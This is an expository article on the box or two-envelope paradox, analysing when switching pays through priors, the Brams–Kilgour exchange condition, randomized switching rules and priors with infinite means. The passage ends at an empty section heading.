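# Brams and Kilgour's box problem: when to switch between two boxes, one holding twice as much as the other

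## The two boxes and the argument for always switching

The box problem is a puzzle in probability and decision theory. A player faces two boxes and knows that one holds twice as much money as the other. The player opens one and may then keep the money or take the contents of the other box. A short calculation seems to show that switching is worthwhile whatever amount the first box holds, which is odd, since the player picked that box at random. Steven Brams, a political scientist, and D. Marc Kilgour, a mathematician, analysed the game in a 1995 article in *Mathematics Magazine*, "The Box Problem: To Switch or Not to Switch". Most other writers use envelopes instead of boxes and call it the two-envelope problem or the exchange paradox. In either version, whether the player should switch depends a good deal on how the amounts were chosen.

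### The game and the terms

A host chooses the smaller amount, S, then puts S in one box and the larger amount, L = 2S, in the other. Both amounts are fixed before the player chooses. The boxes look alike, and the player picks one at random, opens it and finds the observed amount, x. The other box holds 2x if x is the smaller amount and x/2 if x is the larger. The player may switch once. The player cares only about the average amount won, so a chance of gaining $10 exactly makes up for an equal chance of losing $10.

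According to Tyler (2014), in *The Two-envelope Problem*, Brams and Kilgour described the host as starting with the larger amount, putting it in one box and half of it in the other. Starting with the smaller amount and doubling it gives the same game, as long as each pair of amounts has the same probability. For example, a one-in-three chance that the larger amount is $20 is also a one-in-three chance that the smaller is $10.

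Those probabilities make up the player's prior, which is the set of chances the player gives to each possible pair of amounts before opening a box. In a proper prior they sum to 1. They may come from knowledge of how the host chose S or only from a hunch, but the calculations are the same either way.

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. *Notiser* (1986), a page of short notes in the Swedish philosophy journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, gives the example of a lottery with three tickets and one prize of 75 kronor. Each ticket has an expected value of 25 kronor (a third of 75 plus two thirds of nothing), although no ticket pays 25.

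After the player opens a box and finds x, whether to switch depends on the conditional expected gain, the average change in winnings from switching, given x. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to the pair ($5, $10) and 1/2 to the pair ($10, $20), and the player finds $10. Either the host chose the lower pair and the player opened its larger box, or the host chose the higher pair and the player opened its smaller box. Each case has probability 1/4 before the box is opened, so the two are equally likely given the $10. Switching gains $10 or loses $5 with equal probability, so the conditional expected gain is $2.50.

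If the lower pair instead has probability 4/5 and the higher pair 1/5, a player who finds $10 is four times as likely to hold the larger amount as the smaller. The conditional expected gain from switching is (1/5)($10) − (4/5)($5) = −$2, so the player should now keep the box, even though it holds the same $10 as before.

### The argument for switching

The argument that made the puzzle famous leaves the prior out altogether. It runs like this:

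1. The open box holds x, which is either the smaller amount or the larger.
2. The player picked the box at random, so each of these has probability 1/2.
3. If x is the smaller amount, the other box holds 2x. If x is the larger, the other box holds x/2.
4. The expected value of the other box is therefore (1/2)(2x) + (1/2)(x/2) = 5x/4.
5. Since 5x/4 is more than x, the player should switch.

If the open box holds $100, switching would gain $100 or lose $50 with equal chances, an average gain of $25. But the same reasoning applies to $1 or $1 million. Barrow (2010), a cosmologist who learned of the paradox from Brams and Kilgour's article, noted in his column *Outer space* the awkward consequence that a player who will switch whatever the box holds has no need to open it.

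Schilling (2003), in *A Switch in Time Pays Fine?*, considered a player who must decide with the box still closed. If the argument works for every possible x, it works for the x this player has not seen, and the player should take the other box. But the same five steps then apply to that box, so the player should switch back. By this reasoning, each box would have to be worth a quarter more than the other.

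There is an equally short argument that switching closed boxes gains nothing on average. Barrow hints at it by suggesting that readers imagine the prizes as a £5 note and a £10 note. A player holding one of these at random is equally likely to gain or lose £5 by switching. For any fixed pair S and 2S, the gain or loss is S, so the average is zero.

Many people take this to be the whole solution. Several readers sent a version of it to the economist Barry Nalebuff, who ran a puzzle column in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* (1989), he was unconvinced, with good reason. The argument shows why nobody should pay to exchange a closed envelope, but it does not identify the bad step in the reasoning of someone who has looked inside. Such a person may be right to expect a gain, as was the player above who found $10 under the even prior and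 expected to gain $2.50 by switching.

### Where the argument fails

Step 4 does not follow from step 2. Before the player looks, the chance of holding the smaller amount is 1/2. But step 4 requires the chance of holding the smaller amount *given x*, and the random pick does not guarantee that this is also 1/2.

In an example from Schilling, the host chooses one of three pairs, ($2, $4), ($10, $20) or ($100, $200), each with probability 1/3, and the player knows this. Before the player opens a box, the chance that it holds the smaller amount is 1/2. Because no amount appears in two pairs, opening the box changes that chance to 1 or 0, the largest change possible. A player who finds $10 knows that the other box holds $20, but the formula 5x/4 gives $12.50. A player who finds $20 knows that the other box holds $10, but the formula gives $25.

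With the boxes closed, each has an expected value of $56 in this game, so switching blind gains nothing on average. A player who opens a box can always end up with the larger amount, which averages about $74.67, because the amount inside shows whether to switch. The argument for always switching overlooks this information.

One could object that Schilling's pairs are too far apart to be a fair test. The earlier pairs, ($5, $10) and ($10, $20), do overlap. If they are equally likely, a player who sees $10 has an even chance of $5 or $20 in the other box, so the formula is correct for that amount.

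| Amount found | How often | Other box holds | Conditional expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1/4 | $10 | +$5 |
| $10 | 1/2 | $5 or $20, equally likely | +$2.50 |
| $20 | 1/4 | $10 | −$10 |

Weighted by how often they occur, the gains add up to $1.25 + $1.25 − $2.50 = 0. Switching without looking therefore gains nothing on average, while a player who looks first and switches unless the box holds $20 gains an average of $2.50. The formula understates the gain at $5, and at $20 it gives a gain of $5 when switching is certain to lose $10.

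Gill (2021), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, proved that no proper prior can make the chances even at every amount. Suppose first that S has a finite expected value, m. Players who hold the smaller amount hold m on average, and players who hold the larger hold 2m. If the amount in a player's box gave no information about whether it was the smaller or the larger, these two averages would be equal, but they are not. Where the expected value of S is infinite, Gill first converts the amounts to a bounded scale that keeps them in the same order, and the same comparison then works. Even chances at every amount would require an improper prior, whose weights have an infinite total and so are not probabilities.

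Gill also explains the slip in terms of independence. Because the box is picked at random, whether it holds the smaller or larger amount is independent of S, meaning that learning S would not shift the chances from 1/2. The argument relies on the very similar assumption that this is independent of x, which is not part of the rules.

Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, instead blames the letter x, which stands for the smaller amount in one half of the sum and for the larger amount in the other. Gill finds this diagnosis common among philosophers, who take the writer to be averaging over closed envelopes. It is correct for that case, because a closed box holds more on average if it is the larger one, so a single symbol cannot stand for both averages. But it doesn't help much with Brams and Kilgour's game, where the player has opened the box and seen, say, $10. The other box holds $20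 or $5, and x is $10 in both cases, so any error must be in the probabilities.

### When a coin fills the second box

The 5x/4 calculation is correct in a closely related game, which opens Nalebuff's column. Someone puts money in an envelope and gives it to Ali, then tosses a coin out of sight. They put twice Ali's amount in a second envelope if the coin lands heads, or half if it lands tails, and give that envelope to Baba. If Ali finds $10, Baba has either $20 or $5, each with probability 1/2, so Baba's envelope has an expected value of $12.50.

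This doesn't depend on a prior. The coin was tossed after Ali's amount was fixed and was fair whatever that amount was, so its result is independent of x. In the box problem, the random pick is independent of S, but x depends on which box is picked.

The other half of the paradox disappears as well. Ali can say without looking that a swap has a positive expected gain, but having swapped sight unseen, Ali has no reason to swap back, because the two envelopes are no longer interchangeable. One of them has the coin's extra quarter in it on average. Baba, who might want to copy Ali's reasoning, isn't entitled to it. If Baba finds $20, Ali has $10 or $40, and how likely each is depends on how likely those sums were to go into Ali's envelope in the first place. (Nalebuff adds a complication: the trade needs both players' consent, and Ali can count on the full 25 percent only if Baba would agree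 to trade whatever Baba had found. The solitary player in the box problem has no such worry.)

If Ali's envelope holds $10, the possible pairs are again $5 with $10 and $10 with $20, equally likely, as in the small example. But Ali always holds the $10, whereas the player in the box game holds it only half the time and otherwise has the $5 or the $20. Only the middle row of the table therefore applies to the coin game, which leaves out the other two rows, including the $10 loss that brought the average back to zero.

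Tyler lists five procedures that fit the description "one holds twice as much as the other". The host may fill the second envelope by doubling, by halving or by tossing a coin to decide between them, and then hand the player one of the two envelopes at random. The host may also toss the coin and always hand over the envelope filled first, or always the one filled second. Switching without looking gains a quarter on average if the player holds the envelope filled first. It loses on average if the player holds the one filled second, because with $10 in the first envelope, the player gives up an average of $12.50 to get $10. If the host hands out the envelopes at random and the average amounts are finite, switching makes no difference on average. A player who knows only that one sum is double the other can't tell which procedure the host used, and Tyler rightly complains that many published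 statements of the problem leave it out.

### The puzzle before 1995

The Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik published an early version of the problem in *Mathematical Recreations* (1942); Silver traces it to Kraitchik's French book of 1930. Two people argue over who has the finer necktie and ask a third to judge. The owner of the finer tie must give it to the other as consolation. Each reasons that they may lose a tie whose value they know, but are equally likely to win a better one, so the bet seems to favour both. This reasoning makes the same mistake as the argument for always switching, because someone with a very fine tie is more likely than not to be the one who gives it away.

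Kraitchik also told the story with pennies in purses. He showed that if every number of pennies up to some limit is equally likely, each player's possible gains match the possible losses. Nalebuff recounts that Martin Gardner, who wrote about recreational mathematics, complained that this did not explain the flaw in the players' reasoning, and admitted he had found no simple way to explain it. Nalebuff credits the statistician Sandy Zabell with the first real diagnosis, that gains and losses need not be equally likely at every amount.

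The modern version also seems to have spread mainly through Zabell. The Swedish note of 1986 already has two envelopes, one holding twice as much as the other. According to the note, the problem reached the journal through two Swedish philosophers, the first of whom got it from Zabell. According to Gill, Nalebuff got it from the economist Hal Varian, who also got it from Zabell. Nalebuff posed the puzzle in the spring of 1988, and the 1989 column covered both the game with the coin and the "original" version, as it was called there, which has no coin and the same rules as the box problem.

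So Schilling's date of 1995 for the problem's appearance in print is some years too late. Gale (1991), in *Mathematical entertainments*, had already used boxes in a puzzle called "The other box", in which one box holds three times as much as the other and the player may open one before choosing. Brams and Kilgour therefore took up a known puzzle, and Tyler counts them among those who worked out when a player who knows the probabilities should switch.

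## When switching pays: the exchange condition

A player who knows the prior and finds x needs to consider only two possible pairs, (x/2, x) and (x, 2x). Brams and Kilgour's exchange condition is an inequality between the prior probabilities of these two pairs. It holds exactly when switching has a positive expected gain, given x.

### Deriving the condition

According to Tyler, Brams and Kilgour put the prior on the larger amount, L. Suppose that the possible amounts are separate values, such as whole dollars, and let p(x) be the probability that L = x. The player can come to find x in two ways. With probability p(x)/2, the larger amount is x and the player opens the box that holds it. With probability p(2x)/2, the larger amount is 2x and the player opens the other box. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each case given x is its share of the total, so the chance that x is the smaller amount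 is

p(2x) / (p(x) + p(2x)).

The halves cancel because the player picked a box at random and so was equally likely to find x with either of these two pairs. Finding x rules out all the other pairs but doesn't change the relative probabilities of these two.

Switching gains x if x is the smaller amount and loses x/2 if it is the larger. The expected gain is positive when x · p(2x) is more than (x/2) · p(x), which simplifies to

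2p(2x) > p(x).

For the player who found $10 in the earlier example, the two sides of the condition are 1 and 1/2 if the pairs are equally likely, so the condition holds. If the lower pair is four times as likely as the higher, the sides are 2/5 and 4/5, and the condition fails.

Switching pays when the chance of gaining exceeds 1/3, because the possible gain is twice the possible loss. A player who finds $100 and thinks it 60 percent likely to be the larger amount should still switch, since the expected gain is (0.4)($100) − (0.6)($50) = $10. Bruss and Rüschendorf, in *The Switching Problem and Conditionally Specified Distributions* (2000), extend the calculation to other relations between the two amounts. By their result, the break-even chance is 1/(k + 1) if the larger amount is k times the smaller. In Gale's puzzle, where one box holds three times as much as the other, switching pays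 when the chance of gaining exceeds 1/4.

Many writers put the prior on S instead. The larger amount is 2x exactly when the smaller is x, so if p now stands for the prior on S, the condition becomes p(x/2) < 2p(x). Bruss and Rüschendorf state it in this form and credit it to Brams and Kilgour. Ronald Christensen and Jessica Utts had published a Bayesian treatment a little earlier, in *The American Statistician* in 1992. Neath and Farrar, in *Paradox Problems as a Tool for Understanding Statistical Reasoning* (2019), follow them in giving the chance that x is the smaller amount as p(x) / (p(x) + p(x/2)).

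It is easy to mix up the two versions. Bruss and Rüschendorf define their f as the prior on S, but one of their formulas gives the chance that the other box holds 2x as f(2x) / (f(x) + f(2x)), which is correct only if f belongs to L. Suppose that S is $1, $2, $4 or $8 with equal probability, and the player finds $1. With the probabilities for S, the formula gives an even chance that the other box holds 50 cents, although no box ever does. With the probabilities for L, it correctly makes $2 certain. (The formula for the general case, later in the same article, has the right terms.)

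### When any amount is possible

If the host can choose any amount on a continuous scale, each exact amount has probability zero, so a density f replaces p. The area under f over an interval is the probability that the amount falls in that interval. For a prior on L, switching now pays when 4f(2x) > f(x).

The extra factor of 2 appears because doubling an amount also doubles the width of any interval around it. Suppose the player finds between $10.00 and $10.01. If this is the larger amount, L lies in that same one-cent interval. If it is the smaller amount, L lies between $20.00 and $20.02, a two-cent interval. The odds that x is the smaller amount are therefore 2f(2x) to f(x), compared with p(2x) to p(x) in the discrete case. The gain from switching is still twice the loss, which accounts for the other factor of 2. The same reasoning for a prior on S gives the condition for switching as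 f(x/2) < 4f(x).

| Prior on | Separate amounts: switch when | Continuous amounts: switch when |
|---|---|---|
| Larger amount, L | 2p(2x) > p(x) | 4f(2x) > f(x) |
| Smaller amount, S | p(x/2) < 2p(x) | f(x/2) < 4f(x) |

The simplest example is a flat density, where the smaller amount, S, is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. The larger amount is then equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $200, so its density is half as high. A player who finds an amount x below $100 therefore has a 2/3 chance of holding the smaller amount, and switching gains x/2 on average. A player who finds more than $100 must have the larger amount and should keep it.

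If L is instead uniform up to $100, the player should switch only below $50. Tyler confuses these two cases. In the thesis's example, the smaller amount is uniform between 0 and 1, so the cut-off should be 1. Tyler recommends 1/2, which is correct only when the larger amount is uniform over that range.

Neath and Farrar make a common claim about ignorance, that the chances are even at every x only if the prior on S is uniform, and therefore improper. This is right for separate amounts such as $1, $2, $4 and so on, but on a continuous scale the same factor matters, and a flat density gives a 2/3 chance that the other box holds more, as the example shows. Even chances on that scale need f(x/2) = 2f(x), which a density proportional to 1/x satisfies. Gill makes this point and is puzzled that so many well-known writers settled on the uniform density, when the logarithm of the amount has to be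 uniform instead.

### What the condition means

The player should switch unless the prior on L falls too steeply between x and 2x. Switching pays if the prior falls by less than half over that range when the amounts are discrete, or by less than three quarters when L has a density. Tyler's calculations cover densities proportional to a power of x. The player should switch if the density falls as 1/x, is indifferent if it falls as 1/x², and should keep the box if it falls as 1/x³ or faster. None of these densities is proper over all positive amounts, but a proper prior can follow any of them over part of its range, and the player's decision depends only on its values at x and 2x.

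Bruss and Rüschendorf describe this dependence exactly. Every amount belongs to a chain of doublings, such as $5, $10, $20, $40, and the condition compares only neighbouring amounts in the same chain. The prior's values at $7 and $14 therefore don't affect whether a player who has found $10 should switch.

The advice can therefore change more than once as x grows. Tyler uses a proper prior on L whose density is constant from $1 to $10, a hundred times lower from $10 to $100, a hundred times lower again from $100 to $1,000, and so on. The density is the same at $30 and $60, so a player who finds $30 should switch. A player who finds $70 should keep the box, because the density at $140 is a hundred times lower. At $300 the player should switch again. A larger amount is usually a better reason to keep the box, but this prior has a new range of amounts worth switching above every power of ten.

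### Four possible pairs

Suppose again that S is $1, $2, $4 or $8, each with probability 1/4. The larger amount, L, is then $2, $4, $8 or $16, also with probability 1/4 each. At $1 the exchange condition holds because L cannot be $1. At $2, $4 and $8, the left side, 2p(2x), is 1/2 and the right side is 1/4, so the condition holds. It fails at $16 because L cannot be $32.

| Amount found | How often | Chance it is the smaller | Conditional expected gain | Gain × how often |
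|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/8 | 1 | +$1 | +$0.125 |
| $2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +$0.50 | +$0.125 |
| $4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +$1 | +$0.25 |
| $8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +$2 | +$0.50 |
| $16 | 1/8 | 0 | −$8 | −$1 |

Switching pays at four of the five amounts, and a player finds one of those four in seven games out of eight. But the loss from switching at $16 cancels the gains at the other four, so always switching and always keeping both average $5.625 per game. A player who looks in the box and switches at every amount except $16 averages $6.625, so looking is worth $1 per game. That is a little over half of what perfect knowledge would add, since a player who always got the larger amount would average $7.50.

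Adding a higher pair moves the loss to a higher amount. If S can also be $16, then $16 becomes worth switching, but a player who always switches now loses $16 on finding $32. Every prior with a highest possible amount leads to such a loss, because a player who finds more than half of that amount must already hold the larger of the two amounts. Only a prior with no highest amount can meet the condition for every amount a player might find.

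*Resolving the two envelope paradox* (2021) contains a theorem that contradicts the $6.625 average. According to the theorem, every switching rule has the same average payoff, one and a half times the average of S, even if the player looks first. That is true of rules that ignore x, such as always switching or tossing a coin. But a player who keeps only $16 switches every time they hold the smaller amount, and only three times in four when they hold the larger. This makes their average payoff a dollar higher than the theorem's figure.

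### A cut-off without a highest amount

A player can do better by keeping a large amount even when the prior has no upper limit. Tyler gives S the density 8x·exp(−4x²), a Rayleigh distribution, which rises to a single peak and then falls very quickly. If x is in hundreds of dollars, S is most likely to be near $35 and averages about $44.

For a prior on S, switching pays when 4f(x) > f(x/2). Here that means

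32x·exp(−4x²) > 4x·exp(−x²),

or 8·exp(−3x²) > 1. Taking logarithms gives 3x² < ln 8, and since ln 8 is 3 ln 2, the player should switch when x is below the square root of ln 2. This is about 0.83, or $83.

Unlike $16 in the four-pair game, no amount here makes the player certain of holding the larger sum. The chance of holding the smaller sum falls from near 80 percent for tiny amounts to about 65 percent at $50, 1/3 at the $83 cut-off and 17 percent at $100. A player who switches below the cut-off averages about $79 a game, compared with $66 for one who always or never switches.

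### A player with no prior

This analysis requires a prior, but a player may know nothing about how the host chose the amounts. Such a player can still do better on average than by always keeping the box, using a method that comes from a problem the information theorist Thomas Cover posed in 1987. One person writes two different numbers on slips of paper, and another looks at one slip, picked at random, and guesses whether it has the larger number. Cover remarked that it seems absurd that the guesser could be right more than half the time.

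*Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) traces the solution to work by the statisticians David Blackwell and Bruce Hill. The guesser draws a random number, Z, and treats it as a stand-in for the number they cannot see. Gale describes a version by Blackwell in which a board-game spinner supplies Z. In the box problem, the player draws Z independently of what is in the boxes and switches if x < Z.

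Suppose the boxes hold s and 2s. If Z is no more than s, the player keeps whichever box they opened and averages 3s/2. If Z is above 2s, the player always switches, and again averages 3s/2. But if Z lands between the two amounts, the player switches from s and keeps 2s, and so ends up with 2s either way. That is s/2 better than the average. The expected gain from the rule is therefore

(s/2) · P(s < Z ≤ 2s).

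This is positive for every pair as long as Z has some chance of landing in every interval of positive amounts. Bruss and Rüschendorf suggest an exponential distribution, which meets that requirement. If Z is exponential with a mean of $10 and the boxes hold $10 and $20, Z falls between them about 23 percent of the time and the rule gains about $1.16 on average.

The random pick is essential. Bruss and Rüschendorf discuss a supposed counterexample in which the player always sees the same number, a, and the hidden number is equally likely to be 0 or 2a. No choice of Z gives the player a better than even chance of guessing right. But the player does not pick a slip at random, so this game is not Cover's. It resembles the coin game, in which Ali always holds the envelope filled first.

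The rule guarantees an average gain whatever pair is in the boxes. It does not show that switching is favourable at a particular x. Someone who finds $10 and draws a Z of $12 will switch, but they cannot calculate the conditional expected gain without a prior.

A player who has a prior should use it. In *Gain from the two-envelope problem via information asymmetry*, McDonnell, Grant and colleagues (2011) found that randomized switching gains less than the optimal strategy when the player knows the distribution, although it can still produce a gain when the player does not. In the four-pair game, randomized switching with the exponential Z with a mean of $10 gains about 41 cents on average, while switching at everything except $16 gains a dollar.

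Even the best fixed threshold can do worse than a rule that treats each amount separately. In Schilling's game with the pairs ($2, $4), ($10, $20) and ($100, $200), the player should switch at $2, $10 and $100 and keep the other three amounts, which no single threshold can achieve. Switching below a threshold of $150 gains an average of $16.67, because it guarantees the larger amount only in the highest pair, while a player who recognises all three pairs gains $18.67. Gnedin gives a similar example for Cover's game, where the guesser can be right every time, but not by using a threshold.

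The rule also doesn't guarantee a gain of any useful size. With $100 and $200 in the boxes, an exponential Z with a mean of $10 almost never lands between them, so the gain is about a fifth of a cent. Raising the mean to $1,000 increases the gain to $4.31, but it reduces the gain for boxes holding $10 and $20 from $1.16 to 5 cents. No distribution avoids this trade-off. The intervals from $1 to $2, $2 to $4, $4 to $8 and so on do not overlap, so the chances of Z landing in them add up to at most 1, and most of them must be small.

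Gnedin shows that the number-writer in Cover's game can keep the guesser's advantage as small as they like by making the odds nearly even at almost every number. A host can do the same with boxes. If S is equally likely to be any of the 20 amounts $1, $2, $4, ..., $524,288, the player learns nothing from the amount found about which box holds more, unless it is the lowest or highest amount possible. No rule then gives the player more than a 52.5 percent chance of ending with the larger box.

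## Priors that recommend switching whatever is found

The 5x/4 argument needs a prior that gives the player an even chance of holding the smaller amount, whatever amount the player finds. A player who finds $10 has an even chance only if the pairs ($5, $10) and ($10, $20) are equally likely. The same is true of $20 and the pairs on either side of it, and of every other amount in the chain of doublings. The chain can't have a first or last amount, because finding that amount would show the player which box was which. So infinitely many pairs must all have the same weight. If that weight is more than zero, the total is infinite, and the prior is improper.

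On a continuous scale, a density proportional to 1/x has this property. It puts the same weight on every doubling, so the range from $1 to $2 gets as much as $2 to $4 or 50 cents to $1. Tyler calculates that with this density the expected gain from switching, given that x is found, is exactly a quarter of x, as in the original argument.

According to Gill, someone might want such a prior because a player who knows nothing about S except that it is positive should know just as little about the same sum in another currency. Only the 1/x density meets this requirement for every change of unit. Under it, multiplying both ends of any range of amounts by the same number leaves the range's weight unchanged. If only doublings matter, the player can spread weight over the amounts from $1 to $2 in any way, as long as every doubled or halved range has a copy of the same pattern.

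### Why no proper prior gives even chances

Gill's proof, which compares the average contents of the smaller and larger boxes, rules out a proper prior in the box problem. Bruss and Rüschendorf proved something slightly more general. In the coin game, Ali has even chances at every amount, and they showed that no other way of filling the envelopes can give Baba even chances at every amount too.

Let X and Y be the amounts in the two envelopes. If Y is equally likely to be 2X or X/2 whatever X is, then ln Y is ln X plus or minus ln 2, with the sign decided by a fair coin toss. If X is also equally likely to be 2Y or Y/2 whatever Y is, then ln X has the same distribution as ln Y plus or minus ln 2, with the sign decided by a second, independent toss. So ln X has the same distribution as ln X plus two independent random steps, each equally likely to be ln 2 or −ln 2.

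That is impossible, because independent random steps always spread a distribution out. The proof makes this precise with the characteristic function φ(t), which is the average value of exp(it·ln X). Adding independent quantities multiplies their characteristic functions, and the function for a single step is cos(t ln 2). Therefore

φ(t) = φ(t) · cos²(t ln 2).

For any small nonzero t, the squared cosine is less than 1, so φ(t) would have to be 0. But every characteristic function is continuous and equals 1 at t = 0, so it can't be 0 at points arbitrarily close to t = 0.

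A proper prior can come close, though. Gill cuts off the 1/x density at a lowest and a highest value of S. If those are 1 cent and $1 million, the other box is equally likely to hold twice as much or half as much whenever the player finds between 2 cents and $1 million, which happens in about 96 percent of games. In just under 2 percent of games the player finds more than $1 million, and switching then loses about $720,000 on average, enough to cancel the gains from all the other games.

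The amounts in this example are very lopsided. Half of the time S is below $100, yet its mean is about $54,000. Gill proves that this always happens as proper priors approach even chances: the mean moves further and further above the amounts the player is likely to see. (One of Gill's other examples contains a slip. It gives even chances for a uniform density, where the chance of holding the smaller amount is really 2/3.)

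### The example with powers of two

The puzzle remains without even chances, because switching raises the player's expected amount whenever the chance of holding the smaller amount is above 1/3. Some proper priors meet this exchange condition at every amount the player could find, and these are always-switch priors. Bruss and Rüschendorf report that Brams and Kilgour constructed such priors for both discrete and continuous amounts.

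Schilling takes an example from their article. The smaller amount, S, is $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on without limit, and the probability that S = 2^k dollars is

(1/3)(2/3)^k, for k = 0, 1, 2, ...

These probabilities are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, and they sum to 1. A host could generate them with an ordinary die, starting with $1 and doubling it after each roll until a 1 or a 2 comes up.

Suppose the player finds $2. The boxes hold $1 and $2 with probability 1/3, and the player then has an even chance of opening the $2 box, so the probability of finding $2 in this pair is 1/6. The boxes hold $2 and $4 with probability 2/9, so the probability of finding $2 in that pair is 1/9. Given the $2, the other box therefore holds $1 with probability 3/5 and $4 with probability 2/5. The player is more likely to lose by switching than to gain, but the other box is worth (3/5)($1) + (2/5)($4) = $2.20 on average.

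Suppose the possible pairs are $1 and $2, $2 and $4, $4 and $8, and so on without end, with each pair two thirds as likely as the one before it. If a player finds x dollars, and x is more than 1, the other box has a 3/5 chance of holding half as much and a 2/5 chance of holding twice as much. The expected gain from switching is therefore 10 percent of x. A player who finds $1 is certain to gain by switching, because the other box must hold $2.

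| Amount found | How often | Chance it is the smaller | Conditional expected gain | Gain × how often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | 1 | +$1 | +$0.167 |
| $2 | 5/18 | 2/5 | +$0.20 | +$0.056 |
| $4 | 5/27 | 2/5 | +$0.40 | +$0.074 |
| $8 | 10/81 | 2/5 | +$0.80 | +$0.099 |
| $16 | 20/243 | 2/5 | +$1.60 | +$0.132 |

In the game with four possible pairs, a loss at $16 cancelled the gains at all the smaller amounts. This table has no last row, so no such loss appears. After $2, the entries in the final column grow by a third from one row to the next, so their sum grows without limit.

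Gill uses the same prior and gets the same 10 percent, but prints the chance of holding the smaller amount as 3/5 when it should be 2/5. With 3/5, the gain would be 40 percent.

### Earlier examples

Priors that recommend always switching were published before 1995. In the 1989 column, Nalebuff made the probability that S = 2^n dollars proportional to 2^(−n/2), so each pair is about 71 percent as likely as the next smaller one. Nalebuff concluded that a player with this prior would be indifferent, but would want to switch if the probabilities fell slightly more slowly.

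In fact the prior already recommends switching. A player who finds more than $1 has a 41 percent chance of holding the smaller amount and an expected gain of about 12 percent. Nalebuff's calculation compares probabilities two steps apart in the chain, but the two possible values of S are only one step apart. It would be correct for Baba in the coin game, because if Baba finds $20, Ali has $10 or $40, which are two doublings apart.

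The same column includes an argument from a reader, F. Trenery Dolbear of Brandeis University, that no continuous density can make Baba want to trade at every amount. Dolbear reasoned that the density of Ali's amount would have to fall by less than half between x/2 and 2x, and that any such density has an infinite total. Nalebuff accepted this and looked for the paradox only among discrete amounts.

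But Dolbear's condition leaves out the widening of intervals. If Baba has x, the interval for Ali's amount is four times as wide at 2x as at x/2, so Baba gains on average by trading as long as the density falls by less than seven eighths from x/2 to 2x. Tyler's formula for this version of the game agrees. The density (1/2)(1 + x)^(−3/2) meets that condition at every amount and integrates to 1.

Continuous examples exist for the box problem too. Tyler describes one from the philosopher John Broome, who in 1995 gave S the density 1/(1 + x)² and called priors of this kind paradoxical. The expected gain from switching is then

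x(2x + 3) / (3x² + 8x + 6).

This is positive at every x, but it levels off as x grows, unlike a steady 10 percent gain. If the amounts are in dollars, a player who finds $1 expects to gain 29 cents, and one who finds $10 expects to gain 60 cents. The expected gain never reaches 67 cents, however large the amount found. According to the condition, someone who finds $1 million should still switch, risking a loss of $500,000 for an average gain of about 67 cents.

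In Gale's 1991 puzzle, the host tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If it landed heads n times first, one box holds 3^n dollars and the other 3^(n+1). A player who finds $9 has a 2/3 chance that the other box holds $3 and a 1/3 chance that it holds $27, an average of $11. For any amount above $1, the other box holds on average 11/9 of what the player found, and if the player finds $1, the other box is sure to hold $3. Gale observed, as Barrow did later, that a player who will always switch doesn't need to look in the first box.

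### Why the mean must be infinite

Nalebuff, Gale and Schilling all noticed that the expected winnings in their games are infinite. The same is true of every prior that recommends always switching. Bruss and Rüschendorf call this obvious, and Gill gives a short proof by symmetry.

If a prior recommends switching whatever amount x is found, the mean of S must be infinite. Suppose the mean were finite. Switching without looking would then gain nothing on average, because the player picked the box at random. But this average gain is also the average of the conditional expected gains, weighted by how often each x occurs. If every conditional gain is positive, their average is positive too, which is a contradiction.

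The exchange condition shows where the infinity comes from. Write p_k for the probability that S is 2^k dollars. The condition for switching is 2p_k > p_(k−1), and multiplying both sides by 2^(k−1) gives

2^k · p_k > 2^(k−1) · p_(k−1).

The left side is what the pair with smaller amount 2^k contributes to the mean of S, and the right side is what the pair below it contributes. Every pair must contribute more than the one below it, so the contributions cannot shrink towards zero, and their sum is infinite. In Schilling's example they are 33 cents, 44 cents, 59 cents, 79 cents and so on. The same argument works for a density if one compares the contributions from the ranges $1 to $2, $2 to $4, $4 to $8 and so on.

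The contributions don't need to grow without limit. Tyler examines a prior proposed by Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg in 2003, in which each probability is half the previous one plus a small extra that shrinks quickly. The probabilities Tyler prints sum to 1/2, so they need doubling. Once doubled, they make S $1 with probability 1/6, $2 with probability 1/3 and $4 with probability 11/48. The contributions to the mean start at 17 cents and rise towards a ceiling of about $1.17. The mean is still infinite because each contribution is larger than the last.

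The symmetry proof also covers players who care about utility (how much the money is worth to them) rather than the average number of dollars. Nalebuff argued that if two players always want to trade, their expected utility must be infinite, whatever their attitude to risk. Nalebuff reports a simple explanation from the economist John Geanakoplos. Players who would want to trade whatever they found should be willing to trade before opening anything, but at that stage, if expected utility is finite, it is the same for both envelopes.

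For example, suppose a player values every doubling of their money equally, so that going from $1 to $2 is worth as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. Under the (2/3)^k prior, this player's expected utility is finite, although the mean in dollars is infinite. They should switch if they find $1 but keep the box if they find more, because switching is then more likely to halve their money than to double it.

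### The border between switching and keeping

Schilling's and Nalebuff's examples are both geometric priors, in which every pair is r times as likely as the one below it. The probability that S = 2^k dollars is then (1 − r)r^k. At every amount above $1, the chance that x is the smaller amount is r/(1 + r), and the expected gain, as a share of x, is

(2r − 1) / (2(1 + r)).

Switching therefore pays at every amount if r is above 1/2. If r is below 1/2, it pays only at $1.

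| Ratio r | Chance x is the smaller, above $1 | Expected gain above $1 | Mean of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28.6% | −7.1% | $3 |
| 0.49 | 32.9% | −0.7% | $25.50 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 0 | infinite |
| 2/3 (Schilling) | 40% | +10% | infinite |
| 0.707 (Nalebuff) | 41.4% | +12.1% | infinite |
| 0.9 | 47.4% | +21.1% | infinite |

As r approaches 1, the gain approaches the 25 percent in the original argument, but at r = 1 all pairs would be equally likely, so the prior would be improper.

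At r = 1/2 each pair contributes 50 cents to the mean, so the mean is infinite, but the player is indifferent at every amount above $1. A host could generate this prior by starting with $1, doubling it each time a fair coin lands heads, and stopping at the first tails. The St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a gamble with an infinite expected value, works in much the same way. Gale's game also uses a fair coin, but the larger amount is three times the smaller, so r only has to exceed 1/3, rather than 1/2, for switching to pay. A fair coin gives r = 1/2, which is enough.

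### An infinite mean is not enough

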